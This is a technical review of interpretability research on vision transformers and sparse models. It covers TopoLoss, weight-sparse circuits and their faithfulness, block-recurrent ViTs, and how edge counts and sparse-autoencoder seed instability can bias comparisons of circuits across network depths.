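Ranka and colleagues changed a ViT's organisation during training, rather than pruning a trained network, by using a loss called TopoLoss. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) introduced this loss to imitate the brain, where nearby cells tend to have similar functions. TopoLoss encourages the same pattern among a network's units, and a coefficient α sets its strength relative to the ordinary training loss.

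Ranka and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and used activation patching to compare clusters of neighbouring units with random sets of the same size. In their abstract, they report that the clusters were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as the random sets at α = 1, and that the effect grew steadily with α.

According to the study's code repository, IvLabs' *TopoSAE*, the main model is ViT-S/16, which has 12 blocks, and the test covered 20 classes with three training runs per setting. The repository also lists a comparison ratio of 1.68, presumably from models trained without TopoLoss. If so, clusters had an advantage over random sets even without topographic training, and TopoLoss increased the ratio by about two thirds.

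The ratio can rise without the network using fewer units for a decision. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons respond to stripes. If they are scattered, a group of ten neighbours will contain about one of them. If they sit side by side, a group of ten can contain them all, and patching that group will have a much larger effect, even though the network still uses the same ten neurons. We could rearrange the neurons of an ordinary MLP this way, along with their weights, without changing its output.

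To tell whether TopoLoss also concentrates the computation, we would need to know how many units a decision requires, wherever they are. The roles of single units seem to have changed little, since Ranka and colleagues found no change in standard monosemanticity scores, which measure the extent to which each neuron responds to only one thing.

At α = 1, the average number of active SAE features fell by 11%, which the repository describes as less superposition, but the share of dead features rose 19-fold. Dead features shrink the SAE's usable dictionary, so without knowing how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, we can't tell whether the network became simpler or the SAE captured less of it.

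Ranka and colleagues conclude that neuron-level scores miss real improvements in interpretability. This is plausible for an auditor who wants to disable a function, because a compact group of units is easier to find, but the group may also affect other functions. For example, a cluster could be sufficient for recognising zebras and also necessary for recognising horses.

The repository's only hint about depth comes from TinyViT, a model with 4 layers and a width of 128. Its number of active SAE features fell by only 2.1%, and its patching ratio was highest at α = 0.1 rather than 1. IvLabs suggest that the causal effect may require enough depth. But ViT-S is also three times as wide as TinyViT, and they estimate that the same α put 2.6 times as much pressure on TinyViT's weights. Any of these differences could explain the result.

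A topographic loss is meant to make neighbouring units more alike, but in *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, networks under strong penalties reduced the loss by shrinking their weights instead. A comparison between networks of different sizes would therefore need to match the effective strength of the loss, not just α.

### Language models trained with sparse weights

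The best evidence that sparse weights can lead to small circuits comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the fraction of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

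They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The circuits' nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and their edges are nonzero weights. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with equal overall performance.

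The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quotation mark and record its type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detection signal to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model has to predict the matching mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 edges in total, including those that lead to the rest of the network.

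These results don't contradict the pruning study, partly because Gao and colleagues count edges, while Zhang's main comparison counts nodes. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that sparse weights naturally imply sparse circuits if we treat neurons and residual dimensions as the features. In that sense, the circuits in Zhang's pruned models also became sparser, because they contain far fewer weights.

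The training differs even more. Gao and colleagues' models learned their tasks under the sparsity constraint and could develop solutions that need few connections. DeiT-III had already learned a dense solution, and two epochs of further training may not have been enough to replace it. The constraint was also stricter for the language models. The sparsest ended training with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, and only 1 in 4 of their activations could be nonzero. In the most heavily pruned ViTs, 1 in 10 weights were nonzero. Closing a string is also much simpler than recognising a school bus in a photograph. Without a ViT trained with sparse weights from the start, it's impossible to say which of these differences matters most.

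### The effect of width in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues also made their models wider while keeping the number of layers constant. Wider models achieved a better combination of performance and circuit size. When the number of nonzero weights also stayed the same, wider models performed better and had smaller circuits.

This is partly because doubling a model's width while keeping the same number of nonzero weights halves the average number of connections per neuron and gives the model more ways to arrange its connections. This supports the theoretical argument that width gives features more room, at least when the number of connections is limited, but it isn't evidence about the effect of adding layers.

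Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser without widening the model produced smaller circuits but worse performance. They also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters, so a weight-sparse ViT with a similar number of nonzero weights would be near or beyond that range.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

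Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the "true computations" of the models they come from.

A circuit can perform a task well and still be unfaithful. A mask can remove any of many thousands of nodes, and some combinations of removals may create a solution that the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues train their masks to do well on the task, so the training doesn't penalise such a solution.

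Zhang showed that a mask can find a rule in a ViT that isn't part of the model's normal behaviour. In one test, a mask had to make the logit of one class respond to images of an unrelated class, as if the zebra score had to rise for pictures of violins. Circuits with 19.0% of the original model's nodes did this with 92.9% accuracy on new images. When the images had random labels, which left no rule to learn, accuracy was only 52.5%. Zhang therefore trained the main circuits to match the model's own decisions instead of the labels.

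One of Gao and colleagues' two answers to such concerns was to remove each circuit's nodes from the full model, which severely impaired its performance on the task. This shows that the nodes are necessary, although an unfaithful circuit could also contain necessary nodes.

Their other evidence is more convincing for one particular circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. Gao and colleagues tested longer lists and found this error in the full model as well. The circuit's mechanism implied this mistake even though it lay outside the examples used to find the circuit, which would be unlikely if the circuit were unrelated to the model's computation.

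So the objection doesn't apply equally to every circuit, but it weakens the 16-fold difference as a measure of how much simpler the sparse models are, because that figure averages over circuits that mostly haven't passed such a test. If masking can create shortcuts more easily in sparse models than in dense ones, part of the difference could come from the search for circuits.

Studying a circuit on one task also leaves unclear what its parts do on other inputs. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* addresses this by examining single weights on the full distribution instead of one task at a time.

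### Training for separate clusters

Unlike pruning and TopoLoss, the method used by Golechha and colleagues, whose work Zhang cites, directly rewards separate modules. They trained convolutional networks with an extra loss that discourages connections between clusters of neurons. The clusters came to contain smaller and more distinct circuits for different image classes.

In this case, structural and functional modularity increased together. Unlike with pruning, the network learned its task while connections between clusters were penalized. Wanda scores each weight without considering whether it connects two groups, so it can leave a modular pattern of weights without any pressure to assign different classes to different groups. The experiments by Clune and colleagues also penalized connections while the networks were evolving. But small convolutional networks on simple image sets differ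 greatly from a ViT with 1,000 classes, and a ViT's residual stream lets clusters communicate without direct connections.

Béna and Goodman studied how structure relates to function in toy networks divided into modules. They found that structural modularity generally doesn't guarantee specialised functions except at extreme levels. Even a few connections between two modules can carry enough information for both to take part in the same task. By that standard, a pruned MLP whose clusters are cleaner than chance may still be far less modular than it would need to be for its structure to determine its functions.

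### What weights can reveal about causal clusters

The experiments together give this picture of which properties change:

| Change to the network | Organisation of weights or units | Circuits | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning a trained ViT (Zhang) | More modular weights | Fewer weights, no fewer nodes, same overlap | No consistent change |
| TopoLoss in a ViT (Ranka and colleagues) | Similar units closer together | Neighbouring units more causally sufficient | No change in monosemanticity |
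| Sparse training of language models (Gao and colleagues) | Very few weights | About 16 times fewer edges | Some have one clear meaning |
| Clusterability training of convolutional networks (Golechha and colleagues) | Fewer links between clusters | Smaller and more distinct | Not the main measure |

The number of weights in the model and the number of weights in its circuits changed together in both experiments with sparse weights. The modularity of the weights and the separation of the circuits changed together only when training directly encouraged separate clusters.

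The measures also disagree at the level of single classes. Zhang checked whether the classes whose circuits changed most in size after 70% pruning also changed most in their neurons, SAE features or heat maps. Across the 100 classes, the correlations were all between −0.15 and 0.15, with 95% intervals within ±0.35, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

Weights can mislead partly because they don't show how much each signal varies. Suppose a neuron receives ten inputs from group A, each with a weight of 0.5, and one input from group B with a weight of 0.2. By weight, 96% of its input comes from A. But if A's signals differ by only 0.1 between images of zebras and horses, they change the neuron's input by at most 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If B's signal differs by 50, it changes the input by 0.2 × 50 = 10. A weight graph would group the neuron with A, although B almost entirely determines how the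 neuron distinguishes the two animals.

Zhang's modularity gap also treats each MLP as a separate graph, so it can't detect causal clusters that span several blocks or show whether an attention head connects two apparently separate groups.

A cluster of weights is therefore best treated as a hypothesis until a researcher tests it by ablating the whole cluster. Without this test, a larger modularity gap in a 24-block ViT than in a 12-block one wouldn't show that the deeper model's circuits are better separated. In Zhang's models, the gap rose from 0.27 to 1.03 while the separation between circuits stayed between 0.022 and 0.024.

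## Experiments on whether added layers repeat the same computation

Extra blocks in a ViT might continue what earlier blocks were doing instead of adding new circuits. A 24-block network would then resemble a 12-block one that takes twice as many steps over each stage. Krishna Kumar reported longer plateaus in larger ViTs, which would fit this account, although the plateau lengths depended on the threshold.

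If added layers repeat the same computation, one block applied several times should be able to replace several neighbouring blocks. Researchers have tested this by replacing the blocks of trained ViTs and by training ViTs that apply a single block repeatedly.

### The block-recurrent hypothesis

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of several ViTs by taking the cosine similarity between each token's vector after one layer and its vector after another. In every model, the layers formed a few contiguous phases, with high similarity within a phase and lower similarity between phases.

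Similar residual-stream vectors after successive blocks don't prove that the blocks compute similar things, because each block only adds to the stream. If a token's vector has length 10 and the next block adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 10/√104 = 0.98, whatever the block computed.

Jacobs and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger claim, the block-recurrent hypothesis: a few distinct blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce a trained ViT's activations after every layer. For each layer ℓ, the hypothesis requires:

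average of ‖f_ℓ(x) − B_k^(n_k)(… B_1^(n_1)(x))‖ ≤ ε

Here f_ℓ(x) is the ViT's activation after layer ℓ, and B_j^(n_j) means block B_j applied n_j times. The numbers n_1 to n_k add up to ℓ, k is much smaller than ℓ, and ε is the permitted error. The replacement runs as many blocks as the original, so it reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation.

### Replacing each phase with one block

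To test the hypothesis, Jacobs and colleagues built replacement networks called Raptors. A max-cut algorithm first divides the layers into k contiguous phases. It scores each phase by the average similarity between its layers, including each layer's similarity of 1 with itself, and finds the division with the highest total score.

For example, suppose a network has four layers. Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and all other pairs have 0.3. Dividing the network after layer 2 gives a score of 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, while dividing it after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, so the algorithm chooses the first. In the Base-sized DINOv2, the two phases were layers 1 to 7 and 8 to 12. With three phases, the algorithm also divided layers 8 to 12 after layer 10.

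One block then takes over each phase and learns to match the original network's activations after every layer. Training combines two errors:

L = λ L_TF + (1 − λ) L_AR

For example, under teacher forcing (L_TF), the block receives the original activation after layer 5 and predicts the activation after layer 6. Under autoregressive training (L_AR), it receives its own prediction for layer 5, so its errors can build up as they would in normal use. Jacobs and colleagues lowered λ from 0.5 to 0 early in training, then connected the blocks and trained them together with λ = 0. A three-block Raptor trained with teacher forcing alone reached only 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

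To evaluate the finished Raptors, they trained linear classifiers on the final activations. ADE20k tests how well a model can label every pixel of an image:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| DINOv2 Small | 80.9% | 44.6 |
| DINOv2 Base (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 |

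The Raptor with two blocks recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and the one with three recovered 98%. But DINOv2 Small, an ordinary 12-block model, also reaches 96%, so accuracy alone isn't strong evidence that a Raptor computes the same thing as the original. All three Raptors did worse than DINOv2 Small on ADE20k, which suggests that they lost some detail in individual patches.

The match between activations is more direct evidence, but it is approximate. The cosine similarity between the Raptors' activations and the original activations was mostly above 0.7. At 0.7, even the best rescaling of a Raptor's vector would account for only 49% of the original vector's squared length.

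The repeated blocks also behave slightly differently at each step, because a small network uses the layer number to set a scaling factor for each dimension of the attention and MLP outputs. This scaling raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the three-block Raptor. It could also shrink part of a block's output at one step and enlarge it at another, so a Raptor can keep some of the differences between layers.

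### Swapping layers

Jacobs and colleagues also tested the original DINOv2 Base by replacing one, two or three of its layers with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copies came from the same phase and collapsed when they came from a different phase. This is causal evidence that layers within a phase perform similar computations. But layers in the same phase are closer together on average, which could explain part of the difference.

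The result also shows that the 12 blocks do not all do the same thing, because copies worked only when they came from the same phase.

In smaller experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Raptors reconstructed the activations of untrained ViTs better than those of trained ones. A network can therefore be easy to replace without having learned to reuse a computation, and part of the effect comes from the architecture. Training also matters, because reconstruction of the CLS token became worse once a ViT started to overfit.

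### The effect of stochastic depth

Jacobs and colleagues trained ViT-B/14 models from scratch on CIFAR-100, randomly skipping blocks during training. The skip probability was the same for every block in a model and ranged from 0 to 0.9 across models. They excluded the models with probabilities of 0.7 or more because their training behaved abnormally. Among the rest, higher skip probabilities made layers more similar, and a three-block Raptor reproduced the activations more accurately. Classification accuracy also improved.

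A likely reason is that neighbouring blocks have to accept the same inputs. When training skips block 5, block 6 receives the vector that block 5 would have received. Over many images, block 6 learns to work both with and without block 5's contribution.

Different skip rates can confound a comparison of depths. Suppose a 12-block ViT is trained with a skip rate of 0.1 and a 24-block ViT with a rate of 0.4. The deeper model's layers may be more alike because of the higher rate, even if depth has no effect. The models also differ less in depth during training than their total block counts suggest, because they use an average of 10.8 and 14.4 blocks.

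The skip rate could also affect circuit size, because a circuit search may leave out heads in blocks that can replace each other. The 24-block model could then appear to have sparser circuits because of how it was trained. A researcher would have to check the skip rate in each model's training recipe before attributing a difference between published models to depth.

### Training a ViT with a single block

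Raptor starts from a trained ViT, so it can't show whether a network could learn with repeated blocks from the start. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained such a network, called bViT, which applies a single block 12 or 24 times. They trained bViTs and ordinary ViTs on ImageNet with the same recipe, and left out stochastic depth because randomly skipping blocks would complicate the comparison.

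Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, also trained single-block ViTs, but let the MLP change from step to step while keeping the attention weights the same. Their model, reViT, stores several complete MLPs, called experts, and averages their weights to make one MLP for each step. A small network sets the proportions according to the step's relative position, t/(L − 1), where t counts the steps from 0 and L is the total number of steps. For example, if a weight is 0.4 in one expert and 0.8 in another, and the proportions are 75% and 25%, the merged weight is 0.5.

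The table shows ImageNet accuracy. The first two columns of results come from Byra and colleagues and the last three from Bulat and colleagues:

| Size | Steps | Ordinary ViT (Byra) | One block (Byra) | Ordinary ViT (Bulat) | One block (Bulat) | One block with four experts (Bulat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 78.2% | 68.1% | 79.9% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| Base | 12 | 78.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 76.4% | 83.0% |
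| Large | 24 | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |

Byra and colleagues found that bViT, a Base-sized model with a single block, was only one point less accurate than an ordinary ViT, despite having 8.6 million parameters instead of 86.6 million. Bulat and colleagues found a loss of 6.4 points at the same size. Most of the discrepancy comes from the ordinary ViTs. The one Bulat and colleagues trained was 3.9 points more accurate than Byra and colleagues' ViT, while their single-block model was 1.5 points less accurate than bViT. Better training seems to have helped the model with distinct blocks more, so the small loss in bViT may understate what distinct blocks can contribute.

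Four experts removed the loss at Base size and nearly removed it at Large size. Small needed eight, which raised its accuracy to 80.2%.

### How many different blocks a ViT needs

Byra and colleagues also divided 12 steps between different numbers of distinct blocks, keeping the width at 384:

| Distinct blocks | Times each runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 75.4% |
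| 4 | 3 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 78.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 78.2% |

Six blocks, each used twice, performed about as well as 12 distinct blocks. When the model had only one block, applying it 18 times instead of 12 made little difference, while widening the model from 384 to 768 dimensions steadily improved performance.

Bulat and colleagues trained ViTs at two depths, each with four distinct blocks repeated several times as in Raptor, but without a trained ViT to imitate. The 12-step Base model matched the ordinary ViT's accuracy of 82.8%, and the 24-step Large model reached 83.7%, compared with the ordinary Large ViT's 84.1%. Doubling the number of steps therefore didn't require many more distinct blocks. However, Large is also wider than Base, and a shared block seems to work better at greater width. An ordinary 24-block ViT may also compute something different in each block, even if four distinct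 blocks would have been enough.

### What a shared block does at different steps

Because bViT has only one block, researchers can follow the same head or neuron through the whole computation. Byra and colleagues stopped the Base model after each step and measured its accuracy, which stayed low at first and rose sharply after about six steps. They also found that the CLS token's strongest attention fell on the object in the image most often around the middle steps. After that, the best head became less focused on the object while classification kept improving.

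The neurons also seem to respond to different features at different steps. Byra and colleagues generated images that strongly activated three neurons in the MLP's output layer. The images contained simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later steps. This resembles the progression in ordinary ViTs, but three neurons are too few to show how common it is.

They found stronger evidence by removing parts of the weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix W into separate directions:

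W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Direction i responds to the pattern vᵢ in the input and writes the pattern uᵢ with strength σᵢ. Byra and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each direction mattered at each step, then removed 60% of the directions from the matrix that computes the attention values. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose the directions separately for each step, but only 23% when they removed the same ones at every step. Accuracy also fell when they swapped the selections between steps.

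The steps therefore depend on partly different directions. They also have much in common, because more directions than expected by chance remained in at least 9 of the 12 steps.

The experts in reViT show a similar division of work. In a Base-sized model trained to imitate DINOv2's final output, each expert that dominated did so over a continuous range of steps, much like a phase in Raptor. The training did not specify these ranges. When Bulat and colleagues swapped the experts' proportions in a model with four experts, the similarity between its final features and DINOv2's fell from 0.793 to 0.208 on average.

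Single experts were less clearly specialised, since removing one usually did less harm than random changes of the same size to the merged weights. With eight experts, the merged MLP weights varied in effectively 7.3 directions across the 12 steps of Small but in only 4.0 across the 24 steps of Large. Large's greater width could be the reason for this difference.

### Separating steps from parameters

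Adding blocks to an ordinary ViT adds both computation steps and parameters. Weight sharing can separate them, because repeating a block adds a step without adding weights. Networks with Base's width would compare as follows:

| Distinct blocks | Times each runs | Steps | Weights in the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 85 million |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 85 million |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 170 million |
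| 1 | 24 | 24 | 7 million |

A depth sweep could include a weight-shared network that runs the same 12 blocks twice. If circuits change in this network, the extra steps are enough to cause the change. If they change only with 24 distinct blocks, the extra parameters matter.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses this design for language models. It compares a 12-layer stack that runs four times with an ordinary 12-layer model with the same number of parameters and an ordinary 48-layer model that needs the same amount of computation. The looped models also add the original text embeddings after each pass, so weight sharing isn't the only difference between them and the ordinary models.

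Bulat and colleagues varied the number of steps in a single trained reViT. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.6% with 8 steps to 83.7% with 16, then stayed near that level with 24. Extra steps can therefore improve accuracy without new parameters, at least in a model trained to work at different depths.

### Different circuits in the same weights

A network that applies exactly the same block repeatedly can still perform different computations at different steps, because the block's output depends on the activations it receives. The same weights can contain several circuits that operate at different steps.

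Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, demonstrated this in small transformers that follow arrows from node to node in a graph. They trained a two-layer block to run six times, then froze its weights. Before one further run, they applied a linear map J to the activations h:

h_next = F(J(h))

F is the frozen block. J changes each token separately, so it can't look up the next node on its own. With the same weights in F, the block moved one node forward in 99.6% of cases with one version of J and two nodes forward in 98.2% with another.

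To see how J selected the result, Wu and colleagues transferred attention patterns between runs with and without J, leaving the attention values unchanged. Averaged over three models, transferring patterns from runs with J into runs without J raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. The reverse transfer lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. The choice of computation therefore depends partly on where the heads attend.

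Repeated layers can also do the same thing every time. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied four language models that run a stack of layers repeatedly. In three of them, the activations after each layer and the attention patterns soon became nearly the same on every pass. The layers within the stack still differed from one another, often following the same stages as an ordinary language model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found different mechanisms in two looped designs and no single circuit common to both. Weight sharing alone therefore doesn't determine whether extra steps do something new.

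Shared weights also make circuit size ambiguous. The Base-sized bViT has 12 heads that each run 12 times, for 144 uses in total. A circuit with 36 of these uses contains 25% of them but might involve all 12 heads. Counting uses makes more sense for comparison with an ordinary 12-block ViT, because each head in that model runs only once.

### Matching activations without matching circuits

Raptor reproduces the residual stream after each layer, but different circuits can produce the same stream. Suppose a block in the original ViT increases a token's zebra signal by 4, all through one head. In Raptor, four heads might each add 1. The activations would match exactly, even though Raptor's circuit would need more heads for this step.

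Testing whether the circuits match would require extracting them from both networks at equal faithfulness and comparing the effects of disabling corresponding parts. Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor the studies of bViT and reViT extracted class circuits. Their results show that a ViT can do much of its computation with few distinct blocks, but they don't show how sparse or separate the circuits within those blocks are.

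### What each account predicts as layers are added

The two accounts make different predictions for an ordinary ViT that grows from 12 to 24 blocks at the same width:

| Measurement | Extra blocks repeat existing work | Extra blocks bring sparser, more specialised circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct blocks needed to replace the network | About the same | More |
| Number of heads in a class circuit | Up to twice as many, depending on how many repetitions are necessary | Less than twice as many, perhaps fewer than before |
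| Groups of heads with distinct effects | Same groups, with more heads in each | More groups, or clearer separation |
| Overlap between class circuits | About the same | Lower |

The share of heads in a circuit isn't enough to tell which account is right, because it could halve even if the added blocks only repeated work that the first 12 could do alone.

Repetition can also raise Newman's Q slightly. Take the earlier graph of two triangles joined by one edge, with Q = 0.357. Now give every head a twin with identical effects, connected to the original head and to both copies of each of its neighbours. Each group then has 6 heads and 15 internal edges, and 4 edges join the groups:

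Q = 2 × [15/34 − (34/68)²] = 0.382

Q has increased even though there are still only two groups and no head does anything new.

Ablating heads together could reveal pairs that repeat the same computation. If two heads instead belong to different circuits, ablating each one alone should affect different classes.

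## Measurement effects that can look like an effect of depth

Suppose a typical class circuit contains 10% of the edges in a 12-block ViT and 3% of the edges in a 24-block one. The deeper network may have simpler circuits, or it may have circuits of the same size in a larger graph. Sparse autoencoders, search thresholds and the choice of images can also make networks look different when their circuits are equally sparse and equally separate.

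### How the number of edges grows with depth

In the Vi-CD graph, edges start at the image embedding, an attention head or an MLP. They end at a block's shared attention input, an MLP or the final logits. The attention input of block ℓ can receive signals from the image embedding and from the H heads and one MLP of every earlier block, so it has 1 + (ℓ − 1)(H + 1) incoming edges. The block's MLP has H more because it also receives the output of the heads in its own block. The logits have 1 + L(H + 1) incoming edges in a network with L blocks. Adding everything up gives:

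number of edges = (L + 1)(HL + L + 1)

A model with 12 blocks of 12 heads each has 2,041 edges, of which 870 lead to attention inputs, 1,014 to MLPs and 157 to the logits.

Żukowska and colleagues list nine types of edge but don't give the total number of edges. They also don't specify whether a head connects to the MLP in its own block. The calculation assumes that it does, and without those connections the total would be 144 lower.

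*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) supports this method of calculation with a count for a language model. It reports 32,491 possible edges for GPT-2 small, which also has 12 blocks with 12 heads each. Its graph gives every head separate query, key and value inputs, so each block has 36 attention inputs instead of one. Multiplying the 870 attention edges by 36 gives 31,320, and adding the other 1,014 and 157 edges gives exactly 32,491.

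The table shows what happens to a circuit that always has 204 edges:

| Blocks | Heads per block | Possible edges | Share in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 553 | 36.9% |
| 12 | 12 (ViT-Base) | 2,041 | 10.0% |
| 24 | 12 | 7,825 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 16 (ViT-Large) | 10,225 | 2.0% |
| 32 | 16 (ViT-Huge) | 17,985 | 1.1% |

Going from 12 to 24 blocks, with 12 heads each, cuts an unchanged circuit's share of the model's edges by almost three quarters. Even a circuit that doubled to 408 edges would seem to become sparser, because its share would fall from 10% to 5.2%.

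Percentages of edges exaggerate sparsity in deeper networks, and percentages of nodes do so to a lesser extent. Doubling the number of blocks doubles the number of heads and MLPs but roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. A circuit that kept the same number of nodes and edges would therefore have half its original share of the nodes and about a quarter of its original share of the edges.

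A larger graph can also make circuits look more separate because it lowers their chance overlap. For two random circuits of 204 edges, this overlap is about 0.05 in the 12-block network and 0.013 in the 24-block one. If a search adds some irrelevant edges to every circuit, circuits will share fewer of those edges in the larger graph.

Researchers can see the measurement effect on sparsity by plotting faithfulness against both the number of edges and their share of the network's edges. They can also compare the overlap between each pair of circuits with the overlap between random circuits that have the same number of edges of each type.

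### Thresholds that don't carry over between networks

The right pruning threshold for Vi-CD depends on the network. Żukowska and colleagues used values from 0.016 to 0.072 for the supervised ViT-B, but only about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP, whose logits come from comparing image and text embeddings.

Using the same threshold at every depth could make deeper networks look sparser. Suppose a 12-block network produces a logit of 8 from 80 edges that contribute 0.1 each. With a threshold of 0.05, the search keeps all of them. If a 24-block network produces the same logit from 320 edges that contribute 0.025 each, the search can remove every edge, because removing any one of them changes the logit by less than 0.05. This would leave a very small circuit that no longer recognises the class.

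Matching faithfulness across depths reveals this problem if the rest of the procedure stays the same. In Zhang's pruning study, the apparent effect of pruning on circuit size depended on the order of the images and the handling of LayerNorm.

### Sparsity, reconstruction and stability in SAEs

Sparse autoencoders introduce further choices. Even when a researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations, they can contain different features.

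In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE and varied only the random starting weights.

They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable ones in at most 5%. Both shares depended on the type of SAE and the number of active features:

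| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Suppose the activations of a 24-block ViT are harder to reconstruct than those of a 12-block one. At the same k, this difference appears in the reconstruction error but not in L0. Raising k for the deeper network can equalise the errors, but the table suggests that it would also make the features less reproducible. That drop in reproducibility could then look like an effect of depth.

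It is safer to train SAEs with several values of k at each depth and compare the whole curves of reconstruction error against k, because a difference that appears at only one value of k is weak evidence of an effect of depth.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter comparison that pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

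In Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Within Pythia, overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active features, and rose with longer training. Llama's lower overlap could therefore come partly from its larger dictionary, so comparing the two models can't show an effect of network depth.

Earlier work found much better agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite results for GPT-2 in which such SAEs shared over 90% of their features, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that training at layers 2, 6 and 10 of a language model was robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two.

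This variation could make circuits in the same network look different. If two SAEs each give a zebra circuit of 100 features, and 42 of those features match, the Jaccard overlap is 42/158 ≈ 0.27, although both circuits describe the same computation.

The overlap for causally important features is probably higher. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction. Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their less frequent activation. A search that selects features by their causal effects should therefore mostly choose stable ones, although this experiment didn't involve circuits.

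Some unstable features also seem to be different representations of the same information. If a network uses a two-dimensional plane, one SAE might represent it with features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and another with features at 30, 90 and 150 degrees. The two SAEs have no feature directions in common, but their features span the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane and spread the rest over the whole space. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs also occupied similar subspaces.

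Seed differences add noise to a comparison of depths but don't obviously bias it towards sparser or denser circuits. The amount of noise can vary with layer position, though. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, features generally became more stable in later layers, while some Pythia models did not follow this trend. A difference between block 12 of 12 and block 12 of 24 could therefore come from the stability of late layers rather than from network depth.

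Researchers can train several SAEs with different seeds on each network and check whether the results differ more between depths than between seeds. They can also compare the subspaces that circuits use, rather than matching individual features.

These seed experiments all used language models, so their percentages may not apply to ViTs. Instability seems to be a concern in vision too, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite a method that other researchers developed to stabilise SAEs for vision models. The method ties each feature to examples from the data, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it on text.

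### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can replace one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose describe this effect and a related one, feature absorption, from earlier work on language models. In their example of absorption, an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion" because the specific feature activates instead.

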